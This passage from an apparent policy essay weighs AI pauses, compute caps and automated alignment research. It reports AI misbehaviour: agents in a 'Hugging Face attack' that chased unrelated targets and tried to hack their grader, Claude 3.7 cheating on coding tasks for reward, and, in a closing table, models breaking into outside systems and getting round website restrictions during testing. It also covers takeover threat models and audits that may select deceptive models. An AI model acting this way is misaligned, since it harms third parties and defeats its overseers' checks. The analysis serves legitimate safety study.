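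1. **Log.** The company records every job on its chips, including who or what started it, how long it ran and, for research jobs, the code and data involved.
2. **Classify.** People and AI tools sort the jobs into capability work and other work, and convert time on different chips into a common unit.
3. **Publish.** The company reports the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with likely errors and short descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it classed as non-capability work.
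4. **Verify.** An outside auditor checks the report.

The random sample could be quite effective. If disguised capability research used 10% of the computing in the non-capability category, a sample of 30 projects, weighted by computing, would include at least one disguised project about 96% of the time. The auditor would still have to recognise that project from its description and records.

The hardest step is classifying work as safety or capability research. Dean and Larsen count as capability work anything that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer, so the cap would cover the training on human feedback discussed earlier. This rule makes it harder to pass off capability research as safety work, but it also makes some useful safety work compete with capability research for the same limited chips.

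Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, which would give companies strong reasons to cheat. With additional measures, they think auditors could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total computing, a company that reported using 15% for capability research might really be using 21%. They recommend including the reports first in the safety frameworks that California's SB-53 covers, and later in financial disclosures or another channel with heavier penalties. SB-53's fines are small compared with the value of a lead in AI. Executives might be more afraid of making a false financial statement, and so check their staff's figures carefully.

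### The politics of each instrument

Leicht divides pacing into input limits, such as a computing cap; safety gates, which a developer must pass before continuing; and speed limits, which allow only so much progress at a time. Input limits are popular because they are fairly easy to measure and agree on. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has suggested that Meta might move computing from research to serving customers, and the technology investor David Sacks has made a similar case for building products over pursuing self-improving AI. A company earns money from the chips it moves to serving customers, so a cap costs it less than a pause. But companies would not benefit equally, and Leicht mentions the cynical view that Meta gives up little because it is better at distributing products than at making breakthroughs. Leicht also thinks input limits would be fairly easy to game.

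According to Johnson, Amodei is open to a limit on research computing but prefers safety gates, which block the training or deployment of models that lack matching safeguards. He favors gates because they give companies a reason to build safer technology. A fixed cap gives them no such reason, since it limits careful and careless companies equally. Lifland disagrees and points to Westover's objections to relying on safety cases.

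Speed limits may appeal to politicians who want to prevent runaway self-improvement without becoming experts in alignment. Leicht also sees a case for the AI industry to support them. If progress overwhelms public institutions, a frightened government might shut down a company or take control of the technology, and moderately slowing progress beforehand could prevent that. Without a workable plan, Leicht expects officials to resort to blunt measures, such as a ban on deploying new models.

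Leicht would use input limits, safety gates and speed limits in sequence, which would give governments time to improve their tests while a simpler rule was in force. The AI Futures Project also treats its cap as temporary. Larsen and Dean think the cap might gain a year, which would most likely be too short to prevent AI systems from taking over, and they would use that year to set up a more durable regime.

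## Stopping first and building later

Some people who think a year is too short would halt all frontier development and restart it only when there is good reason to believe that the next step is safe. This reverses the burden of proof in a threshold policy, which lets a company continue until a test shows danger. A poor test can therefore let a dangerous model through under a threshold policy, whereas during a pause it keeps work stopped for longer.

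### Four calls for a halt

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause. In October 2025 it organised a shorter statement against superintelligence. A month later, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presented a treaty drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* set out "Plan A", a year-by-year story of how the US and China might slow down together. The group recommends this plan but does not predict it.

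| Proposal | What stops | For how long | What lifts the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | No stated test |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Development of superintelligence | No fixed period | Scientific consensus on safety, and public support |
| MIRI draft treaty, 2025 | Large training runs, and research that leads towards superintelligence | Possibly decades | Still open; suggestions include a years-long record of success in alignment research |
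| Plan A, 2026 | All new training at first; later, training above a shared ceiling | Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030 | Mutual inspection for the first restart; progress on safety for later steps |

The 2023 letter appeared about a week after GPT-4. It called on developers to spend the six-month pause writing shared safety rules for outside experts to audit, and called for governments to step in if the companies did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the businessman Elon Musk. No leading company announced a pause. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, which it later presented as stronger than GPT-4, and Musk launched his own AI company in July. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time, so the pause would have required a bigger change from the companies trying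 to catch up than from OpenAI, which was ahead.

The 2025 statement set conditions instead of a date. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public firmly supports going ahead. According to the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit, more than 50,000 people signed it, including five Nobel laureates and political figures from the left and the right. In a poll released at the same time, about two in three American adults said that nobody should create superintelligence, at least until someone proves it safe and controllable. The policy analyst Dean Ball objected that the statement didn't explain how a ban would work. The writer Scott Alexander replied that such statements motivate people to work out the details.

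MIRI's treaty is one attempt to do so. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023), borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons and would also have imposed a worldwide moratorium. The MIRI treaty, by Scher and colleagues, would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. The upper limit is a hundredth of the one Belfield proposed for special scrutiny, and lower than what developers used for near-frontier models in 2025, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24). People could still use existing models and build narrow systems such as self-driving cars. Anyone with more than 16 NVIDIA H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

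The treaty also restricts research, because better algorithms would otherwise undo the limit on computing. By the estimate Scher and colleagues use, the number of operations needed to reach a given ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a run of 10^22 operations, which needs no approval, could produce results that originally took 10^24. To enforce the restrictions, governments would interview researchers, encourage whistleblowers and check that permitted runs use only approved methods. Perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the restricted work, which makes enforcement more feasible than it sounds.

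Plan A begins with a similar stop. The US and China declare their computing infrastructure, and the whole world suspends new training while they negotiate. Training resumes in the early 2030s in data centres that each side can inspect, below a capability limit that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they stop again, with models about as capable as the best human experts, and use those models to work on alignment.

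MIRI's plan would forbid dangerous research. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* says that Plan A would instead make frontier companies publish their algorithms, so that others can challenge a risky idea and perhaps have it banned. One reader of *AI 2040* objected that somebody might publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. An author replied that limits on what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge risks and safety cases. Both are right, and the choice between the plans depends on how likely it is that such a method exists and is easy to find, in which case Plan A is reckless.

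### Why years, and how many

Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years, even if AI speeds up the research, because researchers are not within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligent model. Scher and colleagues give a reason: early AI systems doing the research may be too weak to solve the problem, and stronger ones may be misaligned. They think a five-year pause might cut the risk substantially but still not be enough. Governments would also want years to deal with mass unemployment and concentration of power.

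The argument is that nobody knows how hard alignment is, so a treaty should allow for a long halt, which leaders can shorten if the work goes well. This reasoning does not give a specific length for the halt. Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so" instead of one year.

The AI Futures Project gives a more definite upper limit. It suspects that even a good version of a complete stop along MIRI's lines, which it calls "Plan S", would collapse within a decade or so. Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) points out that the American-Russian START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely two years. Cheating also limits how long a stop could last. The project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing AI chips, and that a secret programme running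 on the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. If the race is going to restart anyway, the project would rather it restarted early and under good conditions.

They concede that Plan S is better if the treaty is stable and more capable models would add little to safety. The second condition depends on whether safety research needs newer models.

Lifland proposes that the US pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and only then negotiate. If the talks failed, the US would resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China. Amodei, whose essay Lifland was answering, calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that AI can be built safely.

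### Carlsmith's case for having brakes

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) defends a more qualified position. Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic, wrote the essay in a personal capacity. The argument starts from the fact that safety work takes time. If developers at some stage don't have enough time to make the next stage safe, humanity could permanently lose control of AI. Anyone who accepts this possibility but rejects every serious slowdown has no plan for dealing with it.

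Carlsmith concludes that the world should be able to stop, and should "build the brakes" before it knows whether it will need them. Carlsmith is skeptical of a single pause after which the race resumes as before. A better regime would apply restraint again at each new level of ability, much as company threshold policies were meant to, and offer a realistic way to earn approval for the next step.

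Approval is harder to arrange than a ban. An international body that approves models may need to see algorithms that companies and countries keep secret. It would also concentrate power over AI among a few people, which is one of Carlsmith's main worries about international restraint. A pure ban avoids some of these problems, but Carlsmith doubts it would hold for decades, because research on algorithms is much harder to monitor than chips. If the ban fails after a few years, people will urgently need the approval procedure they put off designing.

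Carlsmith is more hopeful than many about the incentives. Suppose a country that rushes to superintelligence runs a 50% risk of human extinction, and the risk is 60% if its rival gets there first but 10% if neither rushes. Rushing looks sensible if the rival is rushing too, but if the rival waits, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, which winning would hardly justify. Each side therefore has a reason to wait as long as it expects the other to wait. A government that thinks the danger is imaginary has no such reason, though, and would not want the agreement.

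Carlsmith also disagrees with campaigners who want safety researchers to drop technical work and push only for a halt. Carlsmith thinks that even if alignment turns out to be hard, it is well worth learning how to make AI models safe, especially those that would do alignment research themselves.

### Objections to stopping and restarting

A pause may only postpone progress, because computing power and ideas can build up while it lasts and allow a sudden jump when it ends. This build-up is called an overhang. Suppose the chips available for the largest training run double every year. If a three-year pause stops training but not chip production, the first run after it can be eight times as large as the last run before it. Developers would then skip the models in between, which they could have learned from at lower risk. Lifland expects little from Anthropic's six-week delay of pretraining for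 the same reason.

Plan A is particularly exposed if the deal breaks down, because it keeps building data centres during the slowdown. *Plan A by AI 2040* compares them to "dry tinder". If a shortage of computing power would otherwise have prevented a runaway burst of AI-driven progress, the stockpiled chips could set one off. The AI Futures Project proposes putting each country's new data centres where its rival could quickly seize them, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal failed, each owner would destroy its own chips to keep them from the other side. Governments would have to destroy enormously valuable equipment in the middle of a crisis. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* reports that Larsen thinks the build-out is a good idea only if the threat to destroy the chips is reliable, inspection works, and scaling quickly has large benefits.

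MIRI's treaty limits the problem by restricting research and tracking every new chip, but it leaves existing chips in place. Scher and colleagues accept that a country could therefore break out fairly quickly. Decommissioning the chips and the factories might lengthen the time needed to break out to a decade or more, but it would be much harder politically.

Another worry is that investors would leave and not come back. wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that only two forces drive AI, steadily improving chips and a surge of investment. Because the surge depends on its own momentum, wolajacy thinks a pause would probably lead to an "AI winter". wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

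A halt would hurt companies that have borrowed to build data centres. But both MIRI's treaty and Plan A let people go on using current models, which would keep some money coming in, and the published methods would still exist. This objection also conflicts with the previous one, because if investment collapses, few new chips pile up and the overhang is small. A pause could suffer from either problem, or from a mild form of both, but both could hardly be severe at once.

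*Contra Leicht on AI pauses* responds to Leicht's essay *Press Play To Continue*, which argues that the AI race might restart from a worse position after a pause. Leicht holds that the current situation is better than average because little spare computing power has built up, several developers compete, and democracies control the supply of chips. On this view, a pause would replace it with one drawn at random. *Contra Leicht* replies that people pause in order to improve their situation, and that the new one need not be random.

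Leicht granted that the essay had not developed the point well and gave a stronger version. A pause would damage today's companies without reducing the desire for advanced AI. Motivated people would look for other routes, perhaps ones designed to escape notice, and governments might reach advanced AI before companies did. The new methods might not need the rare chips that make today's AI fairly easy to monitor. This is a serious risk for a long pause but a smaller one for a short pause, because a new approach to AI would take years to mature.

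Leicht also expects politicians to pass a bad version, in which the US stops alone without export controls or limits on internal deployment. The critic thinks national security officials would oppose a pause by the US alone, and that the president would either veto it or try to negotiate an international one. Leicht calls the critic's prediction oddly specific, since officials would have to be strong enough to delay a popular pause but unable or unwilling to block it. Leicht is too pessimistic about export controls, at least for the current bill. The data-centre moratorium backed by Senator Bernie Sanders has a clause on them, as a reader pointed out.

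Some critics fear that a pause would never end. Many countries ban human cloning and heritable gene editing, and show little sign of lifting those bans. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds the worry "kind of crazy" and compares it to a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames for fear of never getting warm again. If AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, later generations are unlikely to forget about it, and they can decide for themselves.

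Grace's reply is convincing about demand, since few people want a cloned child, whereas governments and companies would still want more capable AI. It is less convincing about the procedure for lifting a ban, because under the 2025 statement disagreement among scientists or public opposition could each keep the ban in place, and nobody has said how to measure either. Still, the record of arms-control treaties suggests that a halt is more likely to end too early than too late.

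Every year of delay also postpones whatever good safe superintelligence would do, including cures for people who will die waiting. Carlsmith discusses a 2026 analysis by Bostrom, which looks only at the interests of people now alive and favours a delay of a few years at most. A simplified version shows the reasoning. Let *p* be the risk of catastrophe if development goes ahead now, *d* the amount by which another year of safety work would reduce it, and *m* the yearly risk of dying from something else, which superintelligence would remove. Another year's wait is then worthwhile if, approximately,

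d > m × (1 − p)

Carlsmith puts *m* at 0.75% for an average person. With *p* at 20%, another year of waiting has to cut the risk by at least 0.6 percentage points to justify the delay. For civilisation as a whole, Carlsmith assumes a 0.1% yearly risk of some other existential catastrophe, which lowers the required cut to 0.08 points. A high starting risk makes waiting easier to justify, but how fast the risk is falling matters most.

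If, for illustration, the risk starts at 20% and safety work halves it every three years, people now alive should wait about eight years, and a civilisation that cares about its distant future should wait about 17. Both waits are shorter if safety work progresses faster at first but soon levels off. Carlsmith concludes that at least a few years of delay would probably be worth it under ideal conditions, and possibly many more, but criticises campaigners who would wait for something like a formal proof of safety. Once research has nearly stopped reducing the risk, more waiting does more harm than good.

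Plan A denies that its slowdown means stagnation. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Semafor. In Plan A's scenario, models short of superintelligence bring rapid growth and medical cures in the 2030s. If that is right, halting just below superintelligence would give up much less than halting today.

### Two pauses in biology

Scientists have halted promising research for safety reasons before. In July 1974 eleven American researchers led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter about recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. They asked colleagues everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, or that would insert genes from animal viruses into bacteria. Other recombinant DNA work could continue. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied.

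They used the time to sort experiments by likely danger and to plan protections, including weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with rules that required stronger containment for riskier experiments and kept the most dangerous ones off limits. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the rules into formal guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them later as years of experiments went by without harm.

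The second, longer pause began in October 2014, when the US government stopped new funding for some "gain-of-function" research after several accidents with dangerous microbes in federal laboratories. It covered experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or better able to spread through the air between mammals. The pause affected 21 projects at first, but the NIH soon exempted about half. A consultancy wrote a risk assessment of more than 1,000 pages, the National Academies held two public meetings, and a federal advisory board recommended a new review process. The NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when the government adopted a framework under which a panel would examine the riskiest proposals before they received funding.

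Both pauses ended when the people in charge had a procedure for judging the next experiment, rather than when someone proved the research safe. This supports Carlsmith's preference for repeated approvals over one big pause. The recombinant DNA moratorium also shows that a voluntary halt can work in seven months if the participants agree on what to stop.

The 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments and the 2014 pause in federal funding for gain-of-function research would both be harder to carry out in AI. The scientists in 1974 were a small, mostly academic community who knew one another, depended on public grants and had no products to sell. They could also describe the risky experiments briefly and test their precautions on real bacteria, whereas an AI developer may not know what a training run will produce until it is over. The 2014 pause did not bind privately funded laboratories,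 and withholding federal money would give a government little control over AI companies that pay for their own research. The three years of study that followed did not settle the matter, and in May 2025 the White House ordered another halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, pending a stricter policy.

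## The case for doing safety and capability work together

During the 1974 moratorium, biologists could test their precautions on bacteria they already had. Opponents of an AI pause argue that safety researchers couldn't do the same, because the dangerous models don't exist yet and weaker models are poor substitutes. On this view, developers make AI safe by building a somewhat more capable model, then finding and fixing its faults before they build the next one, so holding back capability work would also hold back safety work.

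### Learning by releasing

OpenAI made this argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). The company defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI systems generally smarter than humans. It planned to release a series of increasingly powerful systems and learn from how people used them, an approach called iterative deployment. It saw little value in planning everything beforehand because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong. OpenAI argued that releasing weaker systems first would reveal mistakes while the stakes were fairly low, leave fewer situations in which developers had only one chance to get things right, and give governments and the public time to adjust.

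OpenAI also called it "a false dichotomy" to talk about safety and capabilities separately. It argued that the two are correlated in many ways and that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* quotes a later statement in which OpenAI explained why it no longer handled releases as it had with GPT-2. OpenAI argued that treating weak systems as if they were dangerous would be the only way to practise for AGI if it arrived in one sudden jump, but that developers can learn from each system how to make the next one safe if AGI arrives as a series of increasingly useful systems.

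A company can learn both from having many users and from having a more capable model. If it stops training but keeps selling its current models, as the 2023 open letter would have allowed, it continues to learn from users. If it withholds a model but keeps training successors, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, it gives up much of what it could have learned from public use while capability work continues. The argument for iterative deployment is therefore stronger against long holds on release than against holds on training.

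Mythos Preview is also good evidence that use reveals faults, since its most concerning behaviour appeared only after the 24-hour check. But Anthropic learned this by monitoring its own employees' use of the model, without releasing it to anyone else.

OpenAI's commitment to continuous release was conditional from the start. In its 2023 post, OpenAI said it would have reason to change course if releases empowered malicious people, disrupted society or accelerated an unsafe race. It also argued that a slower transition to AGI would be easier to make safe, and that developers might need to slow down together at critical points. By August 2026, OpenAI had reached something like one of those points and slowed some of its own work.

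### A pause with too little to study

Opponents of the 2023 letter used similar reasoning against a halt in training. They argued that people rarely get a complex system right the first time, so researchers need to test ideas and learn from failures. A pause would have limited researchers to GPT-4 and weaker models, which the critics believed developers could already align quite well. Governments might also have had to review safety projects for their effect on capabilities, which would have slowed the projects. After the pause, an overhang could have produced a sudden jump in capabilities, leaving less time to learn from each new model.

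The critics compared the years before GPT-3 to an unplanned pause. Until 2020, alignment researchers had nothing like a general-purpose AI to study, so they worked on theory, argued about philosophy and ran small experiments. The critics considered much of that work irrelevant to modern models and some of it misleading. During a deliberate pause, plausible mistakes could again become accepted because no experiment would refute them.

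This comparison is weaker than it looks, because researchers in a pause would still have every model built before it, along with the tools for training and examining those models. They could spend years studying systems that companies normally replace within months. The field also had far fewer people and much less money before 2020, so the lack of models may not explain all of its slow progress.

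Amodei agrees with the critics about 2023, and writes that a slowdown then "made little sense" because developers would have had little to do with the extra time. The models of the day couldn't act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. Amodei compares studying their alignment risks to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. By September 2026, Amodei considered current models an almost endless source of insight and thought an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

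Two developments changed Amodei's mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Progress at that pace could outrun people's ability to understand and control AI. The second was the Hugging Face attack, in which a swarm of agents went after targets unrelated to their task and sacrificed themselves for the group's success. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but no better aligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

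Amodei is probably too dismissive of the value of extra time in 2023. OpenAI's long preparation of GPT-4 made it much better at refusing forbidden requests, so more time could produce useful protection against misuse even then. It is much less clear that more time with GPT-4 would have taught anyone how to control a swarm of agents.

The critics of 2023 were too optimistic in a different way, because full access to a model's weights helps much less when the training score measures the wrong thing. They argued that developers have an advantage over parents and animal trainers because developers can read and change every weight in a neural network. The standard training method, gradient descent, adjusts all the weights in whatever direction improves the model's score. A secret harmful plan would not improve the score, they reasoned, so training should tend to remove it. But the agents in the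 Hugging Face attack also tried to hack the grader that evaluated their work. If such an attack raises the score, gradient descent strengthens the tendency to attack.

The objection that there is too little to study is therefore much weaker than it was in 2023. One can still argue that researchers would learn even more from the next model, but that may be true of every model, so a company can't use this argument to decide when to stop.

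### Trial and error takes time

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) describes how a developer might align a model by trial and error, without first understanding alignment in depth. The developer audits the model several times during fine-tuning, using largely independent methods such as studying its inner workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If the developer finds a warning sign, it looks for the cause, rewinds the fine-tuning as far as necessary and tries again. Once the audits reveal no more problems, the developer starts using and selling the model, but keeps monitoring it and returns to training if new warning signs appear.

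Anthropic had already combined safety and capability work on a small scale. It tested partly trained versions of Claude 3.7, found the model cheating on programming tasks to earn a reward, and partially fixed the problem by adjusting the training.

Repeating the cycle may eventually select a model that is good at passing audits. Let *a* be the chance that one attempt at training produces an aligned model, and *s* the chance that a misaligned model passes every audit. If aligned models always pass and the attempts are independent, the chance that the first model to pass is misaligned is

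(1 − a)s / (a + (1 − a)s)

With *s* at 1%, this probability is about 1% if half of all attempts succeed, but about 50% if only one in a hundred does. A long run of failures is therefore a bad sign even if the last attempt passes, because it suggests that *a* is low. Anthropic thinks that a developer with many excellent audits could repeat the cycle thousands of times. With only two or three audits and some bad luck, a handful of repetitions could be too many.

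The essay concedes that aligning a model of roughly human ability could be extremely slow and expensive. In that case, the plan works only if competition and regulation let developers take as long as they need. The essay also expects the method to become unreliable for models that reason much better than people do. This version of trial and error requires developers to hold the model back after every failed audit, even though trial and error is often presented as the alternative to doing so, and nobody knows in advance how many audits will fail.

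### Work that serves both ends

Training on human feedback, discussed earlier, makes a model both safer and more useful, and opponents of a pause think most alignment methods do the same. If they are right, a rule that stops capability work will also stop a lot of alignment work.

The overlap also makes safety progress hard to measure. In 2024 Ren and colleagues compared scores on safety benchmarks with general ability across dozens of models. On many of the benchmarks, more capable models and models trained with more computing power did better. A company could therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues called this "safetywashing" and proposed that safety research concentrate on goals that researchers can measurably separate from general ability.

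Safety work that also improves capability needs little protection from competition. Customers want a model that follows instructions, so companies will train for that anyway. They have much less commercial reason to pay for expensive monitoring, or for security that slows down their own staff. A hold is most useful for tasks like these, few of which depend on training a more capable model first.

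In a 2023 post, OpenAI acknowledged that progress in both safety and capability was not enough, and that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress had to rise. This seems a reasonable test for research that advances both, though it measures only the amount of work. A project that adds two units of safety for each unit of capability would pass easily, but some work may also need a minimum number of years.

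### Research that takes years in sequence

In *A note about differential technological development* (2022), Nate Soares of MIRI argued that most projects of this kind do more harm than good. He imagines that aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 consist of separate five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four projects that each take 25 years, because every step depends on the one before.

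The work takes at least 25 years, however many people join. If AGI is 26 years away, a discovery that brings it two years closer is fatal because it leaves only 24 years, even if the same discovery completes all 900 person-years of separable work. Soares expects the slow part to be conceptual. Someone may have to spend years developing the right ideas, as Einstein did with general relativity, and sometimes a field has to wait for a new generation that grew up with the old ideas and can see their flaws.

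One reader of the post objected that Soares's examples come from mathematics and theory, whereas engineering speeds up greatly when more people work on it, as it does in wartime. Another answered that alignment was not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knew how to do it even in principle, but that many engineers could help once someone found a workable approach.

The same discussion includes an example of research that has to wait for better models. Researchers can mostly interpret the filters that a deep network learns from a large collection of photographs, but not those that a shallow network learns from handwritten digits. An interpretability researcher who had only the shallow network might have concluded that filters can't be interpreted. But once the deeper network exists, the researcher can study it for years without anyone building a bigger one.

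Another objection is that developers don't need a complete theory of alignment in advance. If they can align a model of about human ability through craft and experience, they can use it to help align the next one. This works as long as alignment stays ahead of capabilities at each step, which would probably require an agreement not to build models more powerful than anyone knows how to align. Under such an agreement, developers would still have to wait, but for several shorter periods instead of one long one.

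AI researchers may also shorten the sequence itself by thinking faster than people do, but only up to a point. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains why a million automated researchers would not work a million times as fast as one. Many experiments have steps that must wait for earlier ones. Researchers also have to divide up the work, learn from each other's results and avoid repeating them. Copies of the same AI model could easily share code and notes, but they would also share biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

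These limits apply to research in general, including capability research. They are a special problem for safety only if safety work contains longer chains of dependent steps than capability work does. Soares argues that alignment contains long chains but doesn't compare them with those in capability research. One reader of the post suggested that capability research needs less deep thought because developers can scale up what they already have and experiment with tweaks.

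### When a pause is worth most

If AI will make safety researchers more productive, a company that can pause only once has a reason to delay the pause. Suppose the pause can last six months, and AI doubles the output of the company's safety researchers today but will multiply it by five next year. Pausing now would yield as much research as a year of unaided work, and pausing next year would yield as much as two and a half years.

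Some safety researchers conclude that a careful company close to the frontier should first train stronger models at nearly full speed, until AI makes its software research about three times as fast. They expect little risk of an AI takeover during this stage, and they doubt that rivals would slow down if the company did. More capable models would also give the company better research assistants, more convincing demonstrations of danger and more realistic material to study, as well as money and influence.

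Amodei similarly argues that a safety-minded company can do more to improve its rivals' practices if it leads the field, but admits that being ahead also accelerates the field.

During this stage, the company would spend most of its safety budget on preparation. It would publicise the risks, learn how to get reliable safety research out of AI models, and build security strong enough to stop a government from stealing its models. Past the threefold speed-up, the drawbacks of going faster would grow and the benefits would shrink. The company would then work towards one of three outcomes: AIs trustworthy enough to take over research from people, a long pause shared with its rivals, or slowing down alone and letting others overtake it.

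Other advocates of a late pause are more specific about where to stop. They imagine a responsible company that leads its rivals by 1 to 12 months, and argue that it should stop when its models are just capable enough that, if aligned, they could do all AI research, including safety research. The company would then spend most of its lead making those models trustworthy, and keep the rest for the models' own safety work after it hands the research over to them. Weaker models would help less, while stronger ones would add danger for little gain, because people would still have to understand the research before relying on it.

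As exceptions to this plan, a company should stop earlier if it can't control models of that ability, or if its lead is large enough for several pauses. It should also slow down early if its security is poor and its foreign rivals advance mainly by stealing from it, since slowing down then also slows the rivals. The plan's supporters don't consider even the standard version safe. They think a takeover by a misaligned AI may still be the most likely outcome, because so little time is available.

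Soares's argument is a strong one against building capable models first, but a weaker one against a late pause in itself. A six-month pause gives a long-running research project six more months whether the pause comes early or late. But a company that speeds up to gain a six-month lead and then waits six months is only back on its original schedule. If its rivals have sped up as well, everyone has less time than before.

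A late pause also depends on a company being willing to stop when its models are most valuable. Westover compares a late pause to braking at the edge of a cliff, because the company may pass the right point without noticing. Supporters of a late pause expect that companies will in practice keep building past the point where they should have stopped. An early pause yields less research per month, but companies can pause while their models are less dangerous and the temptation to continue is weaker.

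### AI as a safety researcher

The case for waiting depends on how much AI can contribute to safety research. Carlsmith considers automated alignment research especially important because safety progress is otherwise slow. Experiments in 2026 show that AI can already do part of this research very well.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave AI agents the open problem of training a strong model when only a weaker model is available to supervise it. The problem is a stand-in for people supervising AI that is smarter than they are. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and built on the results. A score of 0 meant no improvement on supervision by the weak model, and 1 meant that the strong model did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. According to Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, nine agents did better than human researchers,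 reaching 0.97 after five days and 800 hours of combined research, at a cost of about $18,000.

In August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reported a broader test, in which AI agents had to design training methods and data to reduce ten known alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods reduced all ten significantly. The improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents had not trained on, to longer conversations with an auditor, and to models up to 4.7 times larger.

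Twenty-eight experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to design a method for the same benchmarks, and their methods did worse than the agents'. Giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't help. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the humans, because they each submitted a single design without revising it, and the study compared those designs with the agents' best methods.

The agents also largely preserved the models' general abilities. The models became safer without becoming more capable, which is good evidence that safety and capability work can be separate, at least for failures that researchers already know how to measure.

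Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* notes that it did not test whether the improvements it reports last when a model goes through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. If such training undoes them, a developer can't finish the safety work first and then return to capability work. It would have to repeat the safety work after each round of training, or do both at once. This may be the best practical argument for combining the two, and it would apply even if they were easy to tell apart.

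Both experiments gave the agents a score to improve. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that much of alignment research has no such score. Deciding whether the evidence shows that a new model is safe, for example, is a vague task that people find hard to supervise. Even if no AI agent tried to sabotage the research, the agents could produce a convincing safety assessment with a serious error that neither they nor the humans notice. The developer would then go ahead, wrongly believing it had solved the problem, whereas a developer that finds no solution at least knows it has failed. The shared biases that Trammell describes increase this risk, because a thousand copies of one model may all overlook the same error.

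A possible answer is to have the agents work on the problem of checking. *Can we safely automate alignment research* proposes using them to run many experiments on how to evaluate AI research and how to detect models that secretly work against their developers. Researchers can test many of these methods by planting known errors or training deliberately deceptive models, then counting how many the method catches. Better methods would let people trust the agents with vaguer questions. It is uncertain how well a method that catches planted errors would catch errors that researchers did not anticipate.

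People may also be too slow to check the agents' research. The nine agents did 800 hours of research in five days, about 20 working weeks for one person. If a careful review takes a tenth as long as the research, one reviewer would need two weeks to check those five days of work. Thousands of agents could produce far more safety research during a six-month pause than the company's experts could read. A company that plans to stop late would therefore have to train reviewers and test its checking methods well before the pause begins.

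## Does the danger wait for release?

A company that plans to pause late has to avoid doing serious harm before then. Staged release and deployment licences carry a similar risk. They hold a model back from the public while its developer goes on testing and using it, so they protect people only if the model does little damage before release.

In 2026 several models got into other people's systems while their developers were still testing them or using them in-house.

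| When | What happened | What the model was doing | Had its developer released it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | A Claude model got into an outside organisation's system | A cybersecurity test | No, it was an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 |
| From April | Three Claude models got into three organisations' systems | Cybersecurity tests | No, and Anthropic does not plan to release one of the three |
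| June | An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare portal | Research for OpenAI staff | It was an internal agent without the safeguards of public models |
| July | OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face | A cybersecurity test | Mostly not; GPT-5.6 Sol, which selected partners already had, played a small part |
| Reported in August | Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet | A test by the UK's AI Security Institute | To vetted organisations, from June |
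| Reported in October | Claude models got around restrictions on real websites | Evaluations and staff use | In at least one case, yes |

### Harm during testing

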